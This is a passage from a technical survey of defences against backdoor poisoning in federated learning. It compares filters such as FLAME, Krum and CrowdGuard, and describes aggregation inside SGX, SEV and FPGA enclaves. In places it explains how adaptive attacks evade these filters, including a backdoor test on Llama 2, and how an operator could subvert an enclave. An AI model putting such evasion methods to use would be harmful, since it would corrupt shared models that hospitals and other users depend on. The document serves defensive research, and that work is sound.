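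Errors have made some published attacks look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues found a mistake in 3DFed's code that impaired DeepSight, one of the defences it was tested against. A3FL became much less effective once they corrected an error in how it inserted its trigger.

### Honest clients who look suspicious

Uneven data can make the filter reject an honest client even without an attack. Suppose the fifth client in the example is an honest hospital with unusual patients, and its update is (0.2, 0.9). Its cosine distance from the other four is between 0.60 and 0.87, so FLAME rejects it just as it rejected (0, 5). FLAME keeps no record of earlier rounds, and it may reject the same hospital every round if its patients always differ. The model would then learn little about those patients. In a federation of ten clients, FLAME can reject up to four per round.

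Rejecting honest clients also helps the attacker. If one of ten clients is malicious and the filter rejects four honest ones, the malicious client's share of the average rises from a tenth to a sixth. Nguyen and colleagues say this effect is why several competing defences fail, and Dao and colleagues' benchmark suggests that it affects FLAME too.

In that benchmark, 10% of clients were malicious, the server selected 10 of 100 clients per round, and the CIFAR-10 images were unevenly distributed. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, and it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates. Rounds with an attack contained about 1.5 malicious clients on average, so rejecting clients at random would have been right about 15% of the time. An ordinary pixel trigger worked 84.2% of the time with FLAME, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. Even in rounds with no malicious clients,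 FLAME flagged 39.3% of participants.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested uneven data. When each client's images came from a single category, the filter no longer found the poisoned models, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at zero and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. However, they ran this test in one late round, while Dao and colleagues continued the attack for 300 rounds. The paper by Nguyen and colleagues also describes the data in its main CIFAR-10 experiment as highly uniform in one place and uneven in another.

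Part of the disagreement could come from how others implement FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues report that one group who claimed to have bypassed it had left out clipping and noise, and later corrected the claim. But implementation can't explain all of the disagreement, because other groups have also seen FLAME perform badly. In Chen and colleagues' language-model tests, for example, it had little effect on a backdoor in Llama 2.

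The following CIFAR-10 results show how much the outcome depends on the test.

| Test | Malicious clients | Attack | Success under plain averaging | Success with FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 20 of 100 | Constrain-and-scale | 81.9% | 0% |
| Dao and colleagues | 10 of 100, with 10 clients per round | Pixel trigger over 300 rounds | 58.2% | 84.2% |
| *Hammer and Anvil* | 2 of 20 | Adapted to the rule, honest updates known | 99.6% (with 1 of 20) | 55.6% |
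| *Hammer and Anvil* | 8 of 20 | Adapted to the rule, honest updates known | 99.99% | 98.3% |

The effectiveness of other rules varies just as much with the attack. In Dao and colleagues' tests, Krum held the pixel-trigger attack's success rate to 5.1% when malicious clients took part repeatedly, but a scaled attack in a single round succeeded 75.8% of the time. The scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, which led Krum to select a malicious update. With a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, the repeated attack succeeded 82.6% of the time and the single scaled attack 0.8%.

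Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one, was the best detector overall. On CIFAR-10, about 83% of the updates it rejected were malicious, and it rejected about 83% of all malicious updates. But Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. On handwritten characters, its precision against the pixel trigger was only 26.3%. Another detector, BackdoorIndicator, caught more than 90% of malicious updates in several of the CIFAR-10 tests, but flagged 99.1% of clients in rounds where all were honest.

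IBA, which uses an optimised trigger, succeeded every time against all six detectors. Aggregation may be the wrong place to defend against such triggers, because they can fool even an unpoisoned model.

### Rounds with a malicious majority

FLAME's filter and clipping bound both depend on an honest majority in each round. If most updates are malicious, the densest large group may consist of poisoned updates, and the attacker may have chosen the median length. Nguyen and colleagues varied the malicious share from 25% to 60%. At exactly half, FLAME accepted every model, and above half it failed to stop the attack.

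The share of malicious clients in a round can be much higher than their share among all clients when the server selects only a few at a time. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random, at least half of those selected will be malicious in 2.5% of rounds, or about 13 times in 500 rounds. If only 10 of the 100 are malicious, this happens about once in 1,500 rounds, which is six or seven times in a run of 10,000.

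Tests rarely include such rounds on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of participants, but selected between 60 and 90 clients from a population with 25 malicious ones, so honest clients remained in the majority. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes tests that select 10 of 100 clients per round but keep the number of malicious clients within the limit that each defence assumes. Federations of phones can largely solve the problem by selecting more clients per round. A federation of ten hospitals has no more clients to add, although the malicious share stays the same if all ten take part in every round.

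The sixth premise therefore has good support for large rounds in which honest clients' data are fairly similar and the attacker doesn't adapt much. A single malicious member is most dangerous in a small federation, where FLAME also looks weakest because there are few updates to compare and the honest ones differ widely.

### Newer defences

Wan and colleagues think defences should not rely on lengths and angles, because these have no necessary connection with a backdoor. Their defence, MARS, looks for neurons that could react unusually strongly to a small change in the input, such as a trigger. The server has neither the trigger nor clean data, so it estimates this sensitivity from the model's parameters alone. It collects the highest 5% of values in each layer and groups clients by how these values are distributed. MARS does not assume an honest majority, and Wan and colleagues report that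 it withstands 3DFed. *Hammer and Anvil* outlines an attack on MARS but leaves testing it to future work.

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha et al., 2026) is designed to reduce the harm to honest clients. It re-examines suspected clients to clear those it wrongly flagged, then replaces each update it still considers malicious with a scaled-down copy of an update from a similar honest client. Abacha and colleagues report that backdoors succeeded less than 2.1% of the time on uneven data and that the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31–32% for the closest defence of similar strength.

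Other defences use clean data held by the server. FLTrust, for instance, compares each client's update with one the server trained on a small trusted dataset. Tusar and Sazid tested their own variant, RepGuard, which compares how the models represent data internally. With very uneven intrusion-detection data, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 48%, compared with 86% for FLTrust. RepGuard did best against weak triggers, where the backdoor succeeded 10% of the time. When the trigger changed the input strongly, no defence they tested helped, and the backdoor succeeded about 95% of the time.

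*Hammer and Anvil* combines a filter such as FLAME or Krum with further training of the global model on clean data after each aggregation. The filter removes poisoned updates that deviate a lot, and the extra training weakens backdoors planted by small deviations. Either part fails on its own. For example, a single malicious client out of 20 got a backdoor past the extra training 87.5% of the time. The three best combinations, one of them built on FLAME, withstood every attack in the paper, including those by the attacker who sees the honest updates. It remains a conjecture that the two parts can cover every possible deviation.

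The CIFAR-10 version needed 2,000 clean examples, or 4% of the training data. Dao and colleagues exclude defences that need clean data from their threat model because a server holding such data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. *Hammer and Anvil* suggests getting the examples from public data, volunteers or one trusted client. Ten hospitals might agree on such a dataset, but if one of them supplies it, the others have to trust that hospital not to poison it.

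## Aggregating inside a processor enclave

The fifth premise in the case for trusted hardware is that attested code in an enclave can inspect updates that the operator cannot read. FLAIRS puts its enclave on an FPGA, but most published systems use an ordinary processor, including one from Google and one from Meta.

### How an enclave keeps the operator out

An operating system, and anyone who controls it, can normally read the memory of every program on the machine. With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which much of the research uses, a program puts its sensitive code and data in an enclave, a reserved area of memory. The processor encrypts the enclave and stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it.

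*Voltran* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the reserved area as 128 or 256 MB in most versions of SGX. The 2.7-million-parameter network from FLAME's CIFAR-10 tests takes up about 11 MB at four bytes per parameter, so 50 updates need about 540 MB, more than this area can hold. The processor can encrypt part of an enclave's contents and move it to ordinary memory, but this slows the program down. Newer server processors largely remove the limit, with up to 1 TB of protected memory.

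A distant client also needs to know what code is running inside the enclave. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single instruction. In remote attestation, the enclave produces a report containing this hash, any data the program adds, and a random number used only once, so that the operator cannot pass off an old report as new. On SGX, a separate "quoting" enclave checks the report and signs it with a key that Intel endorses. The client verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

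The client and the enclave then agree on a key, usually by Diffie–Hellman exchange. Suppose both know the numbers 5 and 23. The client picks the secret number 7, computes $5^7$, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 17. The enclave picks 3 and sends 10. The client computes $10^7$ and the enclave $17^3$, and both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key. The operator relays the 17 and the 10, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, it cannot feasibly work out the key from them. The enclave includes its 10 in the signed report so that the operator cannot swap in its own number and share a key with the client.

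An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down. To recover from a crash, it can encrypt its state so that only the same program can decrypt it, and store the result on the operator's disk. This is called sealing. The operator cannot read a sealed file but can copy it or restore an old version.

### One update from client to global model

In the FLAME example with five clients, one honest client has the update (1.1, −0.1). Before sending it, the client asks the server's enclave for a report and checks that the hash in the report belongs to a published version of FLAME. It then agrees on a key with the enclave, encrypts the two numbers and uploads them. The operator's software stores the encrypted message and passes it to the enclave.

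The program in the enclave decrypts all five updates, then filters, clips and averages them and adds noise. Only the new global model leaves the enclave, with a signature that ties it to the attested program. *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation in Trusted Execution Environment for Internet-of-Things* (2023) describes the same process for updates that a blockchain node passes to its SGX enclave, except that the program computes a plain average.

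The operator never sees an update, but it still decides which messages reach the enclave. It could fill four of the five places with clients of its own. If the enclave computed a plain average, the operator could subtract its four updates and recover the fifth. If the enclave ran FLAME, the operator's four clients would form the majority, which the filter treats as benign. The attested program therefore also has to check who the clients are. Takagi and Hasegawa rely on an outside authority to certify that the list of clients is long enough and that the share of malicious ones is below a set limit.

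### Process enclaves, protected virtual machines and GPUs

SGX protects part of a single program, so clients have to trust little code beyond the aggregation rule itself. But ordinary software needs extra support to run inside it. For example, Rieger and colleagues needed a software layer called Gramine to run Python in SGX.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, from the operator's software outside it. Developers can use their normal tools, but an error anywhere in that operating system may expose the updates, and attestation has to cover much more software. Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026) aggregate models from farms this way in *Private Computation Space*. Their attestation report covers the virtual machine, its kernel, the boot settings and the aggregation program.

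IBM Research's *TRUDA Slides* (2021) describe an earlier design on AMD's SEV that also guards against a breached enclave. It splits each update among several aggregators and shuffles the parameters in every round, so an intruder who breaches one aggregator gets only a scrambled fragment. This works for averaging, which treats each parameter separately, but a rule that compares whole updates would need the aggregators to combine their partial results.

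Neural networks run much faster on graphics processors (GPUs), which SGX doesn't cover. Rieger and colleagues ran their method in SGX, but they list Nvidia Confidential Computing, which extends the protection to GPUs, among the enclaves it could use. Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, point to another option, in which the enclave securely hands its heaviest computations to ordinary GPUs. GPU access matters more for screening rules that test each client's model on data, since they have to run every model, than for FLAME, which only compares lists of numbers.

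### What attestation proves

A valid attestation report proves that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave, but not that the program works well. If an enclave ran FLiPD's filter, which can never put a fifth of the clients above its cut-off, attestation would confirm that the filter was running even though the poisoned updates got through.

The hash is also of little use unless someone has read the code behind it. Daly and colleagues publish the source code so that outsiders can read it, build it and obtain the same hash. However, a program may load settings that the hash doesn't cover. If FLAME loaded its noise level $\lambda$ when it started, the hash would be the same whether the operator chose 0.001 or zero. Google's system lets programs load such settings, so auditors have to check that no value can weaken the privacy guarantee. A backdoor defence would need the same check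 for its cluster size, clipping bound and noise.

Attesting the server also says nothing about whether a client's data are honest.

### Robust rules inside SGX

An enclave can run existing aggregation rules unchanged because it works on decrypted updates. Wang and colleagues added several of these rules to their system and report no loss in performance. When the models don't fit in one enclave, Voltran divides the work among several SGX machines.

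*SEAR* was designed for Byzantine failures, in which participants may send anything, whether from malice or malfunction. Clients attest the server's SGX enclave before uploading their updates. The enclave has two ways of storing updates to cope with its limited memory, and it looks for faulty ones by sampling, which is meant to save time without making the global model worse. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) cites another framework, built for the FedML library, that also aims for both privacy and robustness.

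Other early designs focused on privacy. *Flatee* (2021) proposed enclaves as a replacement for multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption, which it described as too slow for real use. *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) ran both the clients' training and the server's aggregation in enclaves, so that neither side exposed the updates.

These systems support the part of the fifth premise about access, since the code inside the enclave can read what the operator can't. They don't make the rules better at finding backdoors, but an enclave can provide a rule with information that no operator would be allowed to see. Two designs use such information instead of comparing clients' updates.

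### A separate yardstick for each client

Prakash and colleagues designed DiverseFL to address the problem that honest clients with unusual data look suspicious. It compares each client's update with the update that client's own data should produce.

Before training begins, every client sends the enclave a sample of 1% to 3% of its data, with the same mix of categories as the whole. In each round, the enclave trains the global model on this sample to get a guiding update, $\tilde\Delta_k$. It accepts the client's real update, $\Delta_k$, only if the two point roughly the same way and have similar lengths:

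$$\tilde\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_k > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 < \frac{\|\Delta_k\|}{\|\tilde\Delta_k\|} < 2$$

The first condition is met when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. A hospital with unusual patients passes because its sample is unusual in the same way. The test doesn't require an honest majority because it never compares clients with each other.

The main tests used 23 clients, each with images from only one or two categories. When 5 clients sent random numbers, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.0% for a server that knew which clients to exclude. With 17 faulty clients, both reached 28.5%, which is low because the 6 remaining clients held images from only some of the ten categories.

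DiverseFL assumes that clients are honest but may malfunction. Its experiments simulated faults with random numbers, identical numbers, reversed signs and swapped labels, all of which change an update drastically. A backdoor can be much subtler. Suppose the guiding update is (0.3, 0.1). DiverseFL's check rejects (−0.1, 0.3), which is at a right angle to it, and (3.0, 1.2), which is about ten times as long. But it accepts (0.28, 0.16), which an attacker could produce by disguising a malicious update to stay close to honest ones. A malicious client could also poison the sample it sends at the start, so that its backdoored update matches the guiding update. The results therefore show that an enclave can distinguish unusual data from broken hardware, which is useful to hospitals, but they aren't evidence of protection against backdoors.

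### Clients that test one another's models

In CrowdGuard, a method by Rieger and colleagues, the server's enclave sends each client's model to enclaves on the other clients, which run it on their local data. Sharing models this way would normally make inference attacks easier, so the models stay encrypted outside the enclaves, and the server's and clients' enclaves attest each other before exchanging any models.

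The test doesn't need examples of the trigger. Rieger and colleagues reason that an attacker can make a model's final answers on clean data look normal, but the backdoor will still show in at least one earlier layer. For each input, the enclave records the output of every layer of the model being tested and measures its distance from the current global model's output at that layer. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for the validating client's own model, subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. Suppose the distances are 0.20 for the client's own model, 0.22 for another honest model and 0.50 for a poisoned one. The ratios are 1.1 and 2.5, and the final scores are 0.01 and 2.25, which makes the poisoned model much easier to distinguish.

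The enclave combines the scores from all layers and categories into one value per model and applies statistical tests for unusual values. If there are any, the enclave splits the models into two groups, discards the smaller group and tests again. Repeating this can expose several different backdoors in one round. The client then votes on each model.

Malicious clients can't alter the program in their enclaves, but they can feed it false data to manipulate their votes. Rieger and colleagues write that the enclaves guarantee the models' confidentiality but not the integrity of the votes. The server therefore groups similar sets of votes, keeps the larger group and adopts the most common set within it. With a simple majority vote on each model, if 49% of the clients were malicious, one honest client's mistake could let a poisoned model through.

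CrowdGuard identified every malicious and every honest model in almost all of its tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The standard test had 9 malicious clients out of 20. Other tests had 49 out of 100, or four malicious and six honest clients that each held a different category of image. CrowdGuard accepted every model in the first round of training from a random model, but the backdoor had no effect at that stage. In the main comparison, the backdoor worked 80% of the time without a defence, 100% with Krum and never with CrowdGuard, which left ordinary accuracy at 62%. In a separate test, the backdoor worked 80% of the time against BaFFLe, where clients vote on the finished model.

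These are the best detection results of any enclave system described here, and they cover the small groups with uneven data where FLAME looks weakest. However, CrowdGuard's designers produced all of them, and the main comparison covers a single round and omits FLAME. FLAME's results in its own first tests were nearly as good, and the attack that later beat it on CIFAR-10 ran for 300 rounds.

CrowdGuard also needs an honest majority and an enclave on each voting client. Hospitals can buy suitable servers. Many phones have enclaves, but phone manufacturers restrict who can use them. Rieger and colleagues suggest letting only some clients vote, although whether most voters are honest would then depend on which clients the server chose.

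### Attesting the client's training

Attestation could show that the clients, as well as the server, are running the right program. Intel's OpenFL software can run training in SGX enclaves on the clients, and the server's enclave checks which code produced an update before using it.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system that runs training normally and puts only a small recorder in ARM TrustZone, an enclave technology common in mobile devices. The recorder logs the order in which the program's parts run and tracks important values such as the learning rate, training data, gradients and model parameters. After training, the enclave signs the log together with the update and a random number from the server, which prevents the client from reusing an old log. The server rejects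 the update if the program left its expected path or if something other than the normal training steps changed the parameters.

In tests with 100 simulated clients, some attacks diverted the program to a malicious training routine, and others replaced the finished update. Under plain averaging, the backdoors worked between 8.4% and 70.5% of the time. With Sentinel they never worked, even when clients' data were uneven. But these attacks do exactly what the recorder is meant to detect. At least one comparison figure also looks wrong, since Krum's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.5% during an attack in which no other method got above 69%.

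Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel also mitigates data poisoning. It makes the training data read-only once the program has loaded them, but it cannot detect images that were mislabelled before then. A client that trains correctly on mislabelled images produces a flawless log, as does an honest client that has unknowingly downloaded a poisoned public dataset.

Attested training is still useful because it prevents attackers from scaling their updates, which single-round model replacement requires. An attacker can then only poison the training data, which is a much weaker attack under plain averaging, although a member of a small federation could repeat it in every round.

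### Clients that audit the server

Takagi and Hasegawa's auditing method addresses a different gap, one that the operator could exploit. Some differentially private training methods can add less noise in total by making each round's noise depend on that of earlier rounds, so the enclave has to remember the earlier noise and which clients have taken part. An operator who restores an old sealed state could repeat a round with different clients and use the results to cancel the noise.

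To prevent this, the enclave shows its current state to a randomly chosen group of clients, who act as auditors, and completes the round only if enough of them confirm that this state follows from the previous one. A malicious operator would need its own clients to make up enough of the group to approve a false state. In a simplified case where a tenth of all clients collude and eight auditors must all agree, the chance that all eight are colluding is $0.1^8$, or one in a hundred million. Takagi and Hasegawa give the same failure rate as an example. The auditors check the server's records but never see an update, so they can't detect a backdoor.

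### Meta's Papaya

Meta's system, Papaya, keeps the usual division of labour, in which phones compute updates and SGX enclaves on the server help add them up. The server works asynchronously, adding updates as they arrive rather than waiting for a whole group to finish. Prakash and colleagues describe Meta's enclaves as performing secure aggregation without checking for faulty clients.

An enclave can help add up updates without reading them. Takagi and Hasegawa mention a technique for this that avoids loading large updates into the enclave. Each client masks its update and uploads it to the ordinary server, then gives the enclave only the short seed that generated the mask. Suppose the updates are again 5, 7 and 60, results wrap around at 100, and the masks are 38, 91 and 24. The server receives 43, 98 and 84, which add up to 25. The enclave adds up the masks and reports 53. The server subtracts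 53 from 25 and gets 72, the correct sum.

Lei and colleagues say that Papaya relies on random masks for individual clients' reports. An enclave that holds only the masks protects privacy with little overhead, but it couldn't run FLAME, because no part of the system has a readable client update. Asynchronous training would be another obstacle. Updates that arrive together may have started from different versions of the global model, so a difference in direction may reveal little about the clients.

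### Google's Gboard system

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a system that moves the training itself into enclaves on Google's servers, which use AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. A phone encrypts its training data and attaches an access policy, which contains the complete Python program that may process the data, along with hashes of the software that runs the program. Before uploading, the phone checks that this policy is in a public log. A key service, which also runs in a group of enclaves, releases the decryption keys only to programs that match the policy. The keys expire, after 30 days in one example, though Google enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

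The main enclave assigns parts of the work to other enclaves after checking their attestation. It can publish a result only if it records the publication with the key service at the same moment. If it crashes, its replacement can resume from the last published result or later, but can't repeat earlier rounds with fresh noise. Operators can see which uploads each round uses, but not their contents.

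Phones no longer have to be available at the right moment to train, so more take part. For a Japanese language model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. The old system included 8.5 million devices in 38 days of training.

Holding all the uploads in advance also lets the program limit and space out each device's contributions, so it can add less noise for the same privacy guarantee. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a device took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the old system, it could take part eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds.

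Daly and colleagues measure the privacy cost in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a single number $\rho$ that adds up over the rounds. It was 0.215 for the best new English model and 0.641 for the production model, after an adjustment to make the two comparable. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast and corrected as many words with the new model as with the old one. A standard formula converts $\rho$ into the more familiar $\varepsilon$:

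$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the two values correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.4 and 6.1. The privacy loss is therefore a third of its earlier value when measured in zCDP, but a little over half when measured in $\varepsilon$.

Daly and colleagues describe no backdoor filter, but their design prevents model poisoning because phones send data and the attested program computes every update. A malicious phone can still upload poisoned text, though the noise bounds the effect one phone can have. This bound grows with the square of the number of cooperating phones, so ten phones raise it from 0.215 to 21.5. The English model drew on 11.8 million uploads. If 0.01% of them came from one attacker, the bound would be about 300,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

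Lei and colleagues also leave out screening, although their farm system has run for up to ten months. They assume that farmers won't poison a model they use themselves. That assumption is reasonable for sabotage, but a backdoor doesn't affect the attacker's own predictions. Large or long-running deployments therefore support only the privacy claim, while the evidence for screening inside an enclave comes from research prototypes.

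Google's access policy accepts any Python program, so it could include a filter. The enclave could also search the raw text for poisoned examples. But a rule such as FLAME would conflict with the privacy guarantee. The noise has to hide the largest change that one person's data can make to the result. If the program only adds up the updates, that change is one clipped update. With FLAME, one person's data can also affect which other clients the filter accepts and where it sets the clipping bound. The result could then change by much more than one update, so the program would need more noise or a new proof.

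## Aggregating inside an FPGA enclave

Comparing every pair of updates is computationally demanding for a processor enclave, so Li and colleagues run FLAME on an FPGA instead. The FPGA must then protect its data and circuit from the operator and let clients check which circuit it is running.

### Why distance calculations suit an FPGA

An FPGA contains a fixed number of simple logic gates and storage elements. Developers program it by choosing how to connect them, so an algorithm becomes a circuit instead of a list of instructions. A file called a bitstream sets the connections. Intel's and Xilinx's chips hold this configuration in volatile memory, according to *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020), so the bitstream has to be reloaded whenever the chip loses power.

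A processor core mostly performs operations one after another on numbers of a fixed width, typically 32 or 64 bits. An FPGA can perform many operations at once on numbers of almost any width, according to Amazon Web Services. Large FPGAs also contain thousands of built-in arithmetic blocks. The Xilinx VU13P has 12,288, according to Zhang, Cheng and colleagues in *FLASH*.

For 50 clients and FLAME's CIFAR-10 network, the 1,225 cosine distances take about 3.3 billion multiplications. These multiplications are independent, so a circuit can do as many at once as it has multipliers. Clustering is harder to parallelize because each step depends on the previous one, but it only has to process the 1,225 distances.

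Graphics processors (GPUs) are also good at computing FLAME's distances, which involves parallel work on short numbers. Zhang and colleagues call GPUs ideal for such work, though they prefer FPGAs for cryptography, where the numbers can be 2,048 bits long. Li and colleagues argue for an FPGA over ordinary processors and MPC but don't compare their circuit with a GPU. A GPU with enclave protection might do just as well.

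### Protecting a chip in someone else's data centre

FPGA manufacturers designed their security features for owners who physically possess the chip. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the owner stores a secret key in the chip at a secure site, encrypts the bitstream with that key, and then sends the device out. The chip decrypts the bitstream internally, so someone who captures the device can neither read the circuit nor load a different one.

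Cloud customers have no physical access to the FPGA, so they can't store a key in it. They need the FPGA to prove its identity remotely, which requires a private signing key. They also share the FPGA with the cloud provider's circuit, called the shell, which works like an operating system, loading the customer's circuit and carrying all its traffic. A malicious provider could use the shell to read every model update.

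Li and colleagues describe two ways to build an FPGA enclave. One relies on a trusted processor built into the chip, and the other on a trusted shell. They put ShEF in the first group. ShEF leaves the provider's shell in place but treats it as hostile.

In ShEF, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and uses it to encrypt the chip's firmware, which contains a private signing key. When the chip starts, it decrypts the firmware. The firmware hashes the security kernel, a small open-source program that controls what is loaded, and creates an attestation key tied to that kernel and that chip. The kernel then hashes the customer's encrypted bitstream and signs a report containing both hashes and a fresh random number. If the report is correct, the circuit's developer releases the bitstream's decryption key. The kernel decrypts and loads the circuit, then monitors the chip's programming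 and debugging ports for tampering.

A second component, the Shield, sits between the customer's circuit and the provider's shell. It encrypts and authenticates everything that leaves the circuit, including data sent to memory outside the chip, so the shell handles only encrypted data. The Shield can also keep counters on the chip for memory that the circuit writes repeatedly, which prevents anyone from replacing a current value with an old one.

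This protection slows the circuit by an amount that depends on how the circuit uses memory. In five test applications, the slowdown ranged from almost nothing for Bitcoin mining to 3.8 times for a small neural network. FLAME mostly reads long lists of numbers in order, so the closest comparison is probably a test that added two such lists. With the faster encryption setting, that test took less than 50% longer than without the Shield.

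Zhao and colleagues never ran all of ShEF in a commercial cloud. AWS did not allow them to install their boot process, so they tested booting and attestation on their own small board. They ran the Shield on AWS's F1 machines and assumed that booting and attestation had succeeded.

*Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* (Zeitouni, Vliegen and colleagues, 2021) resolves a conflict between customers, who want to encrypt their bitstreams, and providers, who want to inspect them because a rogue circuit can damage the chip. An Intel SGX machine checks the design, and a trusted shell runs on the FPGA, taking up less than 1% of a Xilinx VCU118 board. Li and colleagues, who include Zeitouni, say such a shell generates keys, loads and isolates the customer's circuit, and handles its cryptography.

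In *Salus*, developed at Alibaba, Zou, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that off-the-shelf FPGAs have no secret that only the attestation circuit can use, so they instead have a processor enclave on the same machine supply one. The developer leaves an empty storage location in the circuit. Before the shell loads the circuit, the enclave writes a random secret directly into the bitstream at that location and encrypts the result. The chip can decrypt the file, but the shell can't read it. The enclave then sends the circuit a challenge that only a circuit with the right secret can answer. Loading a bitstream overwrites every cell in the customer's area of the chip, so if the secret is there, the rest of the circuit is too.

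Booting took 18.1 seconds in Zou and colleagues' prototype. The method fails if the shell can read the configuration back through the chip's internal configuration port. They assume that the FPGA vendor will provide a version of the port with readback disabled. The port needs close attention because Klix, Hahn and colleagues used it in *Silicon Heist* to get around cloud providers' defences on AMD chips.

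### Who holds the keys

Clients have to trust someone who had access to the chip before the operator did. Some early proposals gave this role to an independent authority that installs a key in each FPGA before it goes into the data centre. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* argues that this only moves the trust problem from the cloud provider to the authority. *Secure acceleration on cloud-based FPGAs* (Englund and Lindskog, 2020) proposes the manufacturer instead, which customers have to trust anyway because it made the chip. ShEF and Salus both give the manufacturer this role.

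ShEF's clients also have to trust the circuit's developer, who generates the key that encrypts their data. If one company both developed the aggregation circuit and ran the server, it could intercept the encrypted updates and decrypt them with its own copy of the key, without touching the FPGA. To avoid this, a group of hospitals could develop the circuit themselves or have an outside firm do it. In FLAIRS, clients agree on keys directly with the enclave, which avoids the problem as long as someone independent has checked the design.

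Publishing the aggregation circuit would make it easier to check, but the bitstream would still need to be encrypted. Both ShEF and Salus put a secret key inside the circuit, so anyone who could read the finished bitstream could impersonate the enclave or decrypt its data.

### FLAIRS step by step

Li and colleagues used a Xilinx VMK180 board, which combines an FPGA with a processor that supports ARM TrustZone. A program called the scheduler runs in an enclave on the processor and controls the FPGA. Clients first attest the enclave and verify the configuration that will process their models. Each client then agrees on its own session key with the enclave, encrypts its local model and uploads it.

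The scheduler decrypts the models, re-encrypts them with a single key and stores them in the board's main memory, so the FPGA doesn't have to handle a different key for each client. However, each model is briefly unencrypted inside the processor enclave. An attacker who broke that enclave could therefore expose them all, even if the FPGA were secure.

Li and colleagues do not list a circuit for decrypting the models when the FPGA reads them back from memory, or say whether the FPGA encrypts the intermediate results it writes there. They also describe the scheduler as checking and loading the FPGA's configuration after receiving the models, although clients are supposed to verify that configuration before uploading them. The order matters little if the attested scheduler does not pass data to the wrong circuit.

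Once the data are in place, five circuits perform the aggregation. Suppose the global model is at (10, 10) and the clients' models are at (11, 10), (10.9, 10.1), (11, 10.2), (11.1, 9.9) and (10, 15).

1. The preprocessor keeps the global model on the chip and subtracts it from each local model as it arrives. This gives the updates from the earlier FLAME example: (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (1, 0.2), (1.1, −0.1) and (0, 5). It also computes their lengths.
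2. The cosine circuit computes the dot product of every pair and divides it by the two lengths. The first two updates have a dot product of 0.9 and are 0.006 apart. The first and the last have a dot product of 0 and are 1 apart.
3. The clustering circuit runs a simplified HDBSCAN that looks for one group containing a majority of the clients. It leaves out the steps that decide whether two dense groups should count as separate clusters, which FLAME never needs. It accepts the first four updates.
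4. The scaling circuit sorts the lengths, takes the median of 1.02 and computes a factor for every update. The factor is 1 for the first three, 0.92 for the fourth and 0.20 for the fifth. This circuit doesn't need the clustering result, so the two run at the same time.
5. The aggregation circuit multiplies the four accepted updates by their factors, averages them, adds the result to the global model and adds noise.

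The scheduler then sends the new global model to the clients. Because the global model is subtracted first, the circuit compares updates rather than whole local models, a choice that FLAME's description left open.

It is less clear how the circuit scales its noise. FLAME multiplies random numbers by $\lambda S$, where $S$ is the median length of the updates, but Li and colleagues mention only $\lambda$. If their circuit leaves out $S$, the noise won't shrink as the updates get shorter. Their random number generator, a Mersenne Twister, also isn't cryptographically secure, and anyone who knows its starting value can reproduce the noise and subtract it. This might not matter for removing backdoors, but it would make the noise useless for differential privacy.

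### The cascade

The simplest way to compare all the updates is to fetch two from memory, compute their dot product and move on to the next pair. But this means fetching each update repeatedly, and the connection to memory has limited bandwidth. In FLAIRS, it is 512 bits wide, so it can carry only sixteen 32-bit parameters at a time.

Li and colleagues avoid most of these reads with a chain of identical circuits, which they call a cascade. Each stage keeps the first update that reaches it. It compares each later update with the one it kept, then passes the later update to the next stage. The stages process five updates, A to E, as follows.

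| Stage | Keeps | Compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E |
| 2 | B | C, D, E |
| 3 | C | D, E |
| 4 | D | E |

This covers all ten pairs, and the chip reads each update from memory only once. Fetching both updates for every pair would have taken 20 reads. With 50 clients, the chip makes 50 reads instead of 2,450. The aggregation circuit can also use the updates kept in the stages, so it doesn't have to fetch them again.

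Li and colleagues state that the cascade reduces the time from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $n$ for $n$ clients. The number of comparisons is still $n(n-1)/2$, but the stages work simultaneously, so the time depends mainly on how long it takes for all the updates to stream past. This requires a stage for nearly every client. If the chip has room for only $s$ stages, it has to run the cascade several times, each time on the updates that no stage has kept yet:

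$$\text{updates read} = n + (n-s) + (n-2s) + \dots$$

With 50 clients and ten stages, the total is 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 150. For a fixed number of stages, it again grows roughly with the square of the number of clients. This seems to have happened in the tests on device traffic, where the cosine step took about 4.6 times as long with 100 clients as with 50.

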